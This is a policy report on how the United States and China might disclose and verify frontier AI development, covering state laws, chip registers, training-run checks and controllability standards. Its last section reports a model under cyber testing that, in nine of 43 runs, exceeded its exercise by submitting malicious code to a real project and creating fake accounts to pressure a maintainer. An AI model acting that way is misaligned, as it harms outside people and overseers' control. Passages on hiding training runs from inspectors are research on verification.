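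New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely. It adds a requirement that developers disclose who owns them, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's memo on the law, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since passed a similar law.

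None of these laws obliges anyone to inform a foreign government, and the information a worried rival would most want to see can stay confidential. California officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies, but the public has no right to see them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The assessments of internal use are also confidential. Anyone in Beijing can read what a company publishes about its safety plans, but the company may remove trade secrets and details that bear on cybersecurity or national security, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes.

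Negotiators could still copy from the domestic laws. Unlike the US-China incident channel, California's law defines a critical safety incident, and the definition includes a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or injury. But state AI laws may not last. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft Senate bill would override them.

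### An agreement that only gives warning

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) works through a test case for disclosure between rivals. The United States and China would each have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of compute on covered chips, and let the other side monitor it. Runs that met these conditions would be legal, and the agreement would not limit their size or what the finished models could do.

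National law in each country would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter without being detected. A jointly run secretariat would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with chip counts. If the figures did not match, it could ask for access to a site. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

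Advance notice has some value even without a cap. If China learns in March that an American company will begin a very large training run in June, it can start a run of its own, strengthen its cyber defences or ask what the model is for. An early response can reduce the coming shift in power and weaken the motive for war. But notice doesn't slow the run, and if Chinese leaders believe the new model will let the United States dominate them, they also learn how long they have to stop the run.

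Daley thinks both sides would want such an agreement only if each expects AI development to continue, does not expect a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and fears the consequences of an emergency response to a surprise more than it values secrecy. If a large enough lead would be permanent, the state behind would welcome the warning, but the state ahead would have no reason to give it. The agreement is therefore easiest to reach when AI seems least decisive, which is also when the motive for a preventive attack is weakest.

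Training compute is also an imperfect thing to declare. Better algorithms keep weakening any fixed threshold, and a developer can make an existing model more capable without a new training run by letting it reason for longer. AI could therefore advance during a year without any notices. Daley expects that negotiators will have to change what they monitor as the technology develops.

### When an honest declaration provokes an attack

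Under the rule of thumb that a state attacks when q × s × L > K, an accurate declaration could start a war. Suppose a strike has a 30 percent chance of working (s = 0.3), a rival would lose 100 if it were dominated (L), and it would lose 10 by attacking (K). If the rival puts the chance of domination, q, at 0.2, it expects an attack to avert a loss of 6 (0.2 × 0.3 × 100), which is too little to justify attacking. If a declaration persuades it that q is 0.6, the expected loss averted rises to 18, and it has a reason to attack. A declaration that lowered q from 0.6 to 0.2 would remove that reason.

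The break-even point is a q of one third. Governments negotiating a disclosure duty don't know what they will have to declare in later years, so they need to know whether the duty would help on average. Suppose full disclosure would either raise a rival's q to 0.6, by showing that the danger is serious, or lower it to 0, by showing that there is none. If the rival's present estimate is 0.2, it must expect bad news one time in three, because its possible later estimates must average 0.2.

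| Rival's estimate before disclosure | Does attacking pay without disclosure? | Chance that attacking pays after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No | 1 in 3 |
| 0.4 | Yes | 2 in 3 |

With these invented numbers, disclosure makes an attack more likely if the rival was complacent and less likely if it was already alarmed.

Sarah Kreps's argument for clarity, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, applies to the alarmed rival. She builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed that states assume the worst when they cannot tell what a rival's new capability is for. From 1945 to 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions, and they had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps asks for only moderate openness about AI, such as published test results and rough figures for training compute, without inspections. Rivals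 that can follow each other's progress should then have less reason to panic.

There is some historical support for the idea that disclosure can reduce the risk of attack. When West German officials discussed nuclear inspections in 1967, they recognised that Moscow would have less incentive to attack them if it could confirm they had no secret bomb programme (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023, *Dual Use Deception*). Unlike West Germany, which had no bomb programme to reveal, the United States and China do have frontier AI programmes, so a truthful declaration may confirm what the other side fears.

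Today's leaders are also probably not alarmed enough for Kreps's argument to apply. If they still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues suspect, they are closer to the complacent rival. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would give rivals plenty of time to learn to interpret each other's disclosures. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, expected AI to do almost all valuable computer work better than people by the end of 2027. On that schedule, governments might start disclosing just as the news became frightening.

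A reassuring declaration may also lower q much less than an alarming one would raise it. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences can nearly always find something that fits their suspicions.

A treaty threshold could also give states an obvious point at which to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that a war over AI is unlikely partly because no such point exists, but military planners might treat a declared run above the threshold as one. Treaty designers could reduce this danger by setting the threshold low enough for notices to arrive every few weeks, so that no single notice looks like the start of a final sprint, though this would require more paperwork and monitoring.

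### When disclosure exposes weaknesses

A declaration can make an attack more attractive without changing anyone's estimate of the danger. Suppose a rival puts q at 0.25, so that an attack would spare it a loss of 7.5 but cause it a loss of 10. If a declaration then showed it how to strike more effectively and raised s from 0.3 to 0.5, the avoided loss would rise to 12.5 and the rival would gain by attacking. Rivals can probably already find the largest data centres by satellite. They would learn more from details such as which building holds the newest chips and how much backup power it has.

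Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why this problem defeats so many agreements. In their model, one state could secretly build a weapon, and the other wants to be sure that it isn't doing so. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, but reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it learns by attacking or building up its own forces.

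The condition for deterring secret cheating is

d[λ + t(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k

Here t is the chance that monitors catch a cheater in one period, and λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon. S is the value that the deal creates, which can go towards rewarding compliance. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished, k is the cost of the secret work, and d is the weight the state puts on the next period. The faster a state could succeed by cheating, the more it has to reveal. With invented values of 0.9 for d, 2.5 for S, 5 for G and 0.1 for k, monitors need a 37 percent chance of catching a cheater when λ is 0.3, and a 59 percent chance when λ is 0.4.

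The need for security limits how open a state can be, and no deal is possible if it requires more monitoring than that limit allows. Coe and Vaynman show that without this limit a deal would always exist, however tempting it was to cheat. A state with no other secrets to protect could let inspectors go anywhere at any time.

Iraq is the worst case they describe. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Thorough inspections would have shown that the programmes were suspended, but would also have helped his enemies reach him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

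States have sometimes found ways to verify arms limits without revealing too much about their forces. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships because spies could see them under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. In the 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two countries agreed on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones.

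Inspectors of an AI training run could learn much that is unrelated to compliance. Daley's examples include how fast a state can bring its chips into use, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a laboratory organises its training. Even summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could combine these reports with satellite pictures, power use and job advertisements to work out when the next model is due. It could also keep the data and analyse it again with better AI, so a state has to consider what its reports might reveal years from now.

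Vaynman and Volpe study 24 types of weapon and weapon platform to see which technologies make this trade-off hardest. They look at how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use and how widely armies and the economy use the technology. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is not widely used, so states could accept inspections that revealed little about the rest of their forces. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed because the technology fell in the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is in use almost everywhere. In 1978 the Soviet Union wanted the talks to cover the American Space Shuttle, which could in principle have attacked satellites, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it would not.

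Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they call an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed when applied to the most general models. This forecast extends their theory beyond the data in their study, which excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and stealth. They describe AI as one of these technologies, so the study is weaker evidence about AI than it may seem.

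If states must declare every training run above a size threshold, nobody has to decide whether a particular run is military or civilian. Declarations could still expose secrets, because the same cluster may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency.

Governments could reduce that risk by putting the largest training runs in separate buildings from classified work. Rockets are a partial precedent. American and Soviet missiles became much easier to tell from space launchers once both countries moved them into underground silos, and in the 1970s the United States stopped asking for inspections in its talks on long-range missiles. Separation would cost money, and companies that sell computing to both the army and the public may resist it.

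When a technology is in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use it rather than whether they possess it. They accept that states could then respond only after the damage was done. A late response may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it would be little help against a superintelligence that had already escaped.

### How much proof is enough

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, but the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about how inspections would work and about parts of the treaty's text. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

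Science could not have settled the dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspection visits, because calculating the chance of finding a secret test does not determine how much risk a government should accept. Suppose that instruments recorded 100 ambiguous tremors in a year, ten of them secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would have a 27 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53 percent chance.

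Daley takes a broader version of this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions, but politicians choose within that range and sometimes exploit the remaining doubt. For example, a country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban stressed how well this might work, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. Both sides had real technical arguments, but neither could prove that its standard was the right one.

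Negotiators would have to agree on the smallest undeclared training run that the verification system must detect, how quickly it must do so, and when to count several smaller runs as one. Opponents of the agreement could cite any imaginable way of cheating as proof that it was worthless. Negotiators couldn't simply dismiss these objections, because some would reveal real defects.

Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. They argue that hawks can block agreements only because each side refuses monitoring thorough enough to satisfy the other side's hawks. The missile talks of the 1980s suggest that the two explanations are hard to separate, because Soviet leaders' view of how much an inspection would endanger them was a political judgement. They dropped their opposition to inspections partly because they decided that their military was hiding waste and incompetence more than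 anything vital.

Doubt can be dangerous even when both sides are keeping an agreement. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They reasoned that a country so good at hiding things would leave little evidence. A government that receives half the data it requested from a rival's AI programme may likewise presume that the other half would reveal a violation.

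### How these problems feed one another

Daley's central argument is that solving one of these problems can make another worse. A state that fears spying gives inspectors less data. The other side becomes less sure that the state is complying, and its politicians demand more thorough checks, which increase the fear of spying. AI speeds up this cycle, because a system that is better at spotting a hidden training run is also better at extracting secrets from innocent records. A better monitor can therefore make an agreement harder to reach. It can also raise the risk of attack, since an uncertain rival may raise its estimate of q.

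Daley has two main proposals for slowing the cycle. The first, which he calls "filterability", is that a check should show whether a state is complying and reveal as little else as possible. The technical body would state exactly what each method could reveal, including to a rival that asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. It would also limit how long anyone may keep the information and let the inspected state check how others had handled it. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work against a determined government.

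His other proposal is to test objections before anyone can use them to block a treaty. Experts from both sides would agree on what a cheater might try and attempt it themselves. They would publish how often it worked and how uncertain that figure is, but keep the methods secret so that cheaters couldn't copy them. A government that wanted more access would then have to point to a tested weakness.

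The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. AI negotiators can't wait that long, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing. These could start now as separate national exercises or unofficial ones, because neither government would have to promise anything.

Daley's proposals would help with spying and disputes over proof but would do little about provocation. News that a rival has begun its largest training run ever would be alarming even if every other detail were filtered out. States can reduce that danger only by choosing what to declare and when.

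States could sensibly begin with incident reports, which can prevent a false alarm and usually reveal little about who is ahead. They could then add notices of training runs, preferably while the runs are still unremarkable. Each side could then compare a worrying notice with earlier ones, having seen that most of those led to nothing dramatic. If a state waited until it had something frightening to announce, both its first declaration and its continued silence could look like a threat.

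Internal use of AI models is the hardest item to decide on. Leaving it out of the disclosures would hide the development most likely to frighten a rival, but a full account would show that rival exactly how far behind it was. One compromise would be to send regular risk summaries, like those California already collects, to the joint secretariat rather than to the other government. The secretariat would tell the other side only whether a summary showed a breach of the agreement. As Coe and Vaynman point out, a third party can play this role only if both states trust it to be impartial and to keep their secrets.

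## Checking declarations about chips and training

A declaration reassures a rival only if the rival can check it. The United Nations (2025) warned in a brief on frontier AI that developers' reports about their own systems cannot replace outside oversight. Hostile governments have even less reason to trust one another's reports. An inspector has to find out where the chips are, what they are being used for, whether the declared training run took place as described, and whether the declaration leaves anything out.

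On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers on how to check declarations about chips and training. The paper divides the methods into three complementary groups. Roughly, oversight-based methods depend on people with access, proof-based methods on evidence that the other side can test by calculation, and infrastructure-based methods on equipment in chips and data centres. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

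*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides verification methods into six "layers": security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle confirm compliance by itself. If the six layers were independent and each had an even chance of catching a violation, together they would miss less than 2 percent of violations. However, Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers develop them much further. With the same odds, the other three layers alone would miss 12.5 percent.

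### Where the chips are

Advanced chips are easiest to count when they are new, because a register can start at the few factories that make them. They become harder to trace with every sale. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may change hands several times, passing from the company that builds the server to one or more middlemen before anyone uses it.

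Press reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, suggest how large the gaps can be. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes the missing 50,000 among its alleged cases of smuggling to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one.) The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling is detected.

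A treaty that let China buy chips openly would remove much of the reason to smuggle them. But China would still have to declare the chips it has, and the United States would have no reliable total to check the declaration against. A frightened government might well base its plans on the figure of 1.6 million.

Large buildings are harder to hide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists features analysts can identify in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres, including long pale-roofed halls, substations, rows of backup generators and cooling towers with large fans. Images taken over several months also show how fast a site is growing. In case studies of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, the images contradicted some of what companies had announced.

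Satellite images cannot show how many chips a building holds or of what type. Sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts are the easiest to detect, while smaller ones may occupy ordinary city buildings. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that infrared images can reveal an undeclared site by its heat, and that analysts can roughly estimate FLOP from electricity use. But a climate simulation can use as much power as AI training, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

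CSET compared ways to locate individual chips: physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and several kinds of electronic location. Only physical inspections and "ping-based" checks met its standards for accuracy, security, verifiability and repeatability. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away. Network delays can only make it look farther away. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

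CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighboring warehouses it is in. An inspector would still have to visit if a chip stopped responding.

Companies are starting to use location checks to enforce export controls. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool covers 100,000 processors, but Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement. China is unlikely to accept software run by an American company as a neutral check, but a treaty could use the same technique with servers that both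 governments controlled. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes export checks that governments could introduce in about a year.

### How large a site inspectors must find

The smaller the training runs an agreement limits, the harder inspectors have to look for them. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a realistic rate for an H100, one chip completes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore need about 29,000 chips, and one of 10^24 about 290. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the larger run would draw about 40 megawatts and the smaller about 0.4 megawatts.

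Current hardware can do the same computation with fewer chips. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips does the work of about 2.5 H100s. The power needed for a given amount of computation has fallen too. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis at 1.11 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts, or 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling.

| Run completed in 100 days | H100s | Power with H100s | B200s | Power at Colossus 2's rate, before cooling |
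|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | 116 | 0.25 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | 1,160 | 2.5 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | 11,600 | 25 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145,000 | 200 MW | 58,000 | 123 MW |

The last row is about the size of the training run for Grok 4, the largest known run on Epoch AI's list. A cheater could use fewer chips than the table shows by training for longer. Over nine months, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 10,700 H100s. Every chip count in the table would also fall by 60 percent if an H100 could perform about 10^15 operations a second, as Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 chips implies. That rate presumably relies on faster, less precise arithmetic.

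At Colossus 2's efficiency, a 50-megawatt site could complete about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Satellites can therefore help check a limit of a few times 10^26 FLOP, but a training run of 10^26 could fit in a site too small to stand out. A run of 10^24 would use about as much electricity as 400 American homes.

To enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for almost every group of a few hundred chips in the world, so they would need a nearly complete register of chips. By Epoch AI's middle estimate, the chips smuggled into China would be enough for about 23 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, or about 2,300 of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors also might not know how many legal runs to expect. Epoch AI warns that, for thresholds far below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP, the number of published models could easily be four times its projections.

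Governments could check a training limit near today's frontier soonest, but it would restrain developers least. The limit of 10^24 FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft would restrain them much more, but until the chip register is good, neither side could confirm that the other was obeying it. If the aim is to prevent an attack, a looser limit that rivals can check may be better than a strict one that leaves them suspecting each other. Governments could lower the limit as the register improves.

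### What the chips are doing

An inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is doing without special tools, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. But cloud companies already keep useful billing records, such as how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software can also look for patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity that suggest training. Ansari reports that such software has been 95 percent accurate across ten types of model. If inspectors screen 1,000 jobs, ten of which are secret training runs, and the software misclassifies 5 percent of each kind, it will flag nine or ten of the secret runs and about 50 legitimate jobs. A cheating state would disguise training as something else, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who does that.

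Chips could also count their own operations. The H100 already has counters, but they are meant for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. One proposal would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which would stop working after using up a licensed allowance. The blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors. Another proposal would seal the chip in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that monitors everything going in and out. Ansari cites an estimate that chip-based metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

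A government would also have to trust whoever designed and made the chip, and nobody can yet prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden back door. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, therefore proposes putting the monitoring equipment outside the chips. In this design, simple devices tap the cables that carry data between servers and turn the traffic into hashes, short digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. The other government receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Inspectors later pick some periods at random, and the operator has to feed the matching data into a sealed computer, which reports only whether the work followed the rules.

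Random sampling can work because a state that wants to cheat secretly has to escape detection every time. The draft's goal is equipment that operators can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors. The equipment would still need guards or cameras to prevent tampering. Technical faults can also look like cheating, for example when a cosmic ray changes one bit and produces a mismatch. The two sides would have to learn from testing which false alarms to expect before they could rely on the system in a crisis.

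Engineers were building early versions of these checks in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. It also describes a test site run by a startup, Lucid Computing, on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures. These are sensible first tests, but they are far smaller than a site with more than a million H100-equivalents.

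### Whether the declared run was the real one

A developer might declare a harmless training run and use the chips for something else. To expose this, checkers can repeat part of the declared run and see whether they get the same result. *SciCheck* (2026) is a system for checking scientists' claims about how they trained a model.

1. The developer divides the run into short segments. For each one it saves the model's state at the start, a list of the data used, and the model's weights (its internal numbers) at the end.
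2. After each pass through the training data, the developer publishes a single hash covering all those records, so that it cannot change them later without detection.
3. A random number that did not exist before that point determines which segments to check. The developer keeps those records and deletes the rest.
4. The checker starts from the saved state, repeats the segment, and compares its final weights with the recorded ones.

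If the developer faked a fraction f of the segments, k random checks would miss every fake with probability (1 − f)^k. When f is 10 percent, 22 checks give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one fake, and 44 give a 99 percent chance. When f is only 1 percent, a 90 percent chance takes about 230 checks. These numbers don't depend on the length of the run.

The comparison cannot be exact, because small differences in drivers and other software change the arithmetic slightly. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that even an honest re-run would have a different hash, so a mismatch does not prove cheating. SciCheck instead measures the distance between the two sets of weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients (the corrections that training makes to the model) and sets the acceptable difference by experiment.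 A wider tolerance reduces false accusations but makes cheating easier to hide.

Some newer methods aim to reduce the work of checking. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), the developer records a "tape" that a checker can read in one pass, which takes substantially less work than repeating the whole run. The checker's work still grows in proportion to the length of training.

Re-running is also politically difficult, because someone has to handle the developer's code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests re-running the code in a data centre that both sides trust, which would ideally report only whether the declaration was correct. It acknowledges that the code could be among a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

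Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to hand over the code. They let a developer prove that it ran a particular calculation on private data without revealing the data. An article on Lawfare explains how the United States and China might use such techniques to check each other's compliance with a treaty. But OVIG describes current proof systems as too expensive and difficult for routine training of large models. The alternative is secure hardware that produces evidence of what software it is running, but attackers can still exploit weaknesses in the chip or its host computer.

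Even a perfect proof covers only the declared run. A developer could complete that run honestly and secretly do another on the same chips. Baker and colleagues therefore propose using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computation a site did, and comparing the total with everything its operator declared.

Sensor errors matter a great deal at large sites. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives 1.5 million H100-equivalents as its latest figure for Colossus 2. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second for each H100-equivalent, the site could perform about 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. A 2 percent sensor error could hide a training run of 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred runs of 10^24. To check compliance with a low limit on training compute, inspectors at the biggest sites would need network taps or something equally detailed.

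### Whether anything is hidden

Most of these methods work only on chips that inspectors already know about. To find a secret site, a government would depend heavily on people who know about it.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but think their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 500 people know and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 99 percent. With 50 people, it falls to 39 percent. In practice the chances are not independent, because a government can frighten all its staff at once. AI could also reduce the number of people a secret project needs, since it already writes most of the code at some leading companies.

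Interviews have similar limits. Inspectors can ask engineers separately about the same project and look for inconsistencies, but this works less well if the engineers are good at lying. Better lie detection might help, though governments could easily abuse it.

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without anyone's permission, and have long done so for nuclear weapons. But a government that has intercepted a message about a secret cluster may be unable to show it to others without revealing the source, and the accused government can dismiss the claim as an invention. Intelligence is more useful when it points to something inspectors can examine. If 30,000 chips are missing from the register and an informant names a warehouse, a visit could settle the matter before either side considers force.

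### Why compute is getting harder to rely on

Epoch AI's figures, updated on 5 November 2026, show how quickly the numbers in an agreement would date.

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5 times |
| Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times |
| Chip performance for the same money | 1.49 times |

Better algorithms add to this. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Once cheaper chips are included, the cost falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year. To keep ability from rising, negotiators would have to divide their limit by three every year. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would fall to about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years. A forbidden run would then need only about 360 H100s instead of 29,000, so an agreement that at first relied on satellites would soon depend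 on the register.

A limit on training also misses ability gained while a model runs, whether from longer reasoning or from many copies working on a problem together. During reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and making those attempts is much like ordinary use. *A system overview* argues that totals for training compute, or the split between training and use, reveal too little. It calls for evidence about each workload, which requires far more intrusive equipment than counting chips does.

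Developers can also spread one run across several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. This may become more common. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have been lengthening by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and expects them to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. After that, developers who want bigger runs will need more chips at once, on one site or several. Inspectors would therefore have to add up work across sites and companies, including companies in different countries. Ansari notes that classifiers become less accurate when developers divide training among cloud providers.

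Inspectors who visited only the leading laboratories would miss many of the chips already sold. Epoch AI points out that a large part of the world's AI compute is not used by those laboratories.

Older chips' share of computing power shrinks quickly. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, a register that included only new chips would cover about 60 percent of the world's AI computing power after one year and 84 percent after two, so starting early is worthwhile even if the first version is poor. But the old chips would still exist, and better algorithms would keep making them more useful to a cheater.

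### What can be checked now

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that states could check some agreements with existing hardware, and that a serious effort could make rules for data centres verifiable within a few years. The timing depends on the exact claim being checked.

| Claim to check | When it might be possible | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
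| A declared data centre has stopped working | Now | Inspectors, power readings and satellite images |
| A declared data centre holds the chips its owner says it does | Now for small samples, about a year for wider checks | Site visits, sales records and location checks |
| A country has no undeclared site above about 100 megawatts | Now, with some doubt | Satellites, electricity data and intelligence |
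| A data centre did only the work its owner declared | A few years, with a serious effort | Network taps, sensors and trusted computers for re-running samples |
| Chips have kept a secure count of their own operations | About five and a half to eight years | New chips in most large data centres |
| Nobody has a few hundred hidden chips | Perhaps never | A nearly complete record of past sales |
| Nobody has a secret algorithm or a hidden copy of a model | Perhaps never | Luck, informants or intelligence |

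It is easier to confirm that a data centre is switched off than that it is doing only permitted work. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), written by a non-expert, suggests that governments pausing training today would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let them turn the data centres back on. Until those tools were ready, a pause agreed in an emergency would therefore be very costly, and the governments would be under pressure to abandon it.

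Ansari warns that by the time verification hardware is developed and widely built into chips, chipmaking may no longer be concentrated enough for a few countries to require it. Network taps and sensors seem more promising for the next few years because operators can add them to chips they already own.

Some algorithms and models may stay hidden however much governments spend on verification, because a better algorithm can fit in a short document and a finished model can be copied onto storage drives that give off no unusual heat. Confirming that a training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP also does not show whether the resulting model is safe. Negotiators can allow for some hidden activity by setting limits well below the point they consider dangerous, so that a cheater would need many months and a lot of chips to reach that point. A rival that knows it would probably detect cheating in time has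 less reason to attack on suspicion.

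## Setting shared standards for controllability

Under a shared standard, examiners would test the AI system and the safeguards around it, because even a perfect count of chips and training runs would not show whether a state can control the AI it has built. Controllability is too broad to test as a single property, but examiners could check five parts of it separately.

### Five parts of controllability

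| Part | What a standard could require | Evidence a foreign government might accept |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions | The system keeps to its task and permissions and leaves outside computers alone | Thousands of trial tasks, some written by the rival's experts, with complete logs |
| Accepts correction | Developers can change the system's behaviour, and the change lasts | Tests before and after a change that the examiners choose, repeated weeks later |
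| Can be stopped | Every running copy shuts down within a set time, through controls the system cannot reach | Surprise shutdown drills, checked with power and network readings |
| Does not deceive its overseers | The system reports what it really did and behaves the same whether or not it thinks anyone is watching | Records from real use, disguised tests and readings of its internal activity |
| Cannot be stolen | Few people and machines can reach the model's weights, and large outgoing transfers are blocked | Attempted break-ins by a team both sides trust, which reports only whether they worked |

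Shutdown is the easiest part of controllability to prove. Inspectors can order a drill without warning and watch a site's power use fall, without needing to see the model. But a drill covers only the copies the owner has declared.

Protection against theft is the most awkward part, because the government asking for proof is also a likely thief. A full description of the locks and network defences would help it plan a break-in.

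An incident in July 2026 showed how a capable system can fail to follow instructions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the model's cyber safeguards off. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

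Nine runs in 43 is 21 percent, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between 11 and 35 percent. A standard would have to require a far lower rate, and showing that a model meets it would take far more testing. To be 95 percent confident that a model oversteps in fewer than one task in 10,000, examiners would need about 30,000 runs without a lapse. At that rate, a company whose agents did a million tasks a day could still see up to 100 lapses a day.

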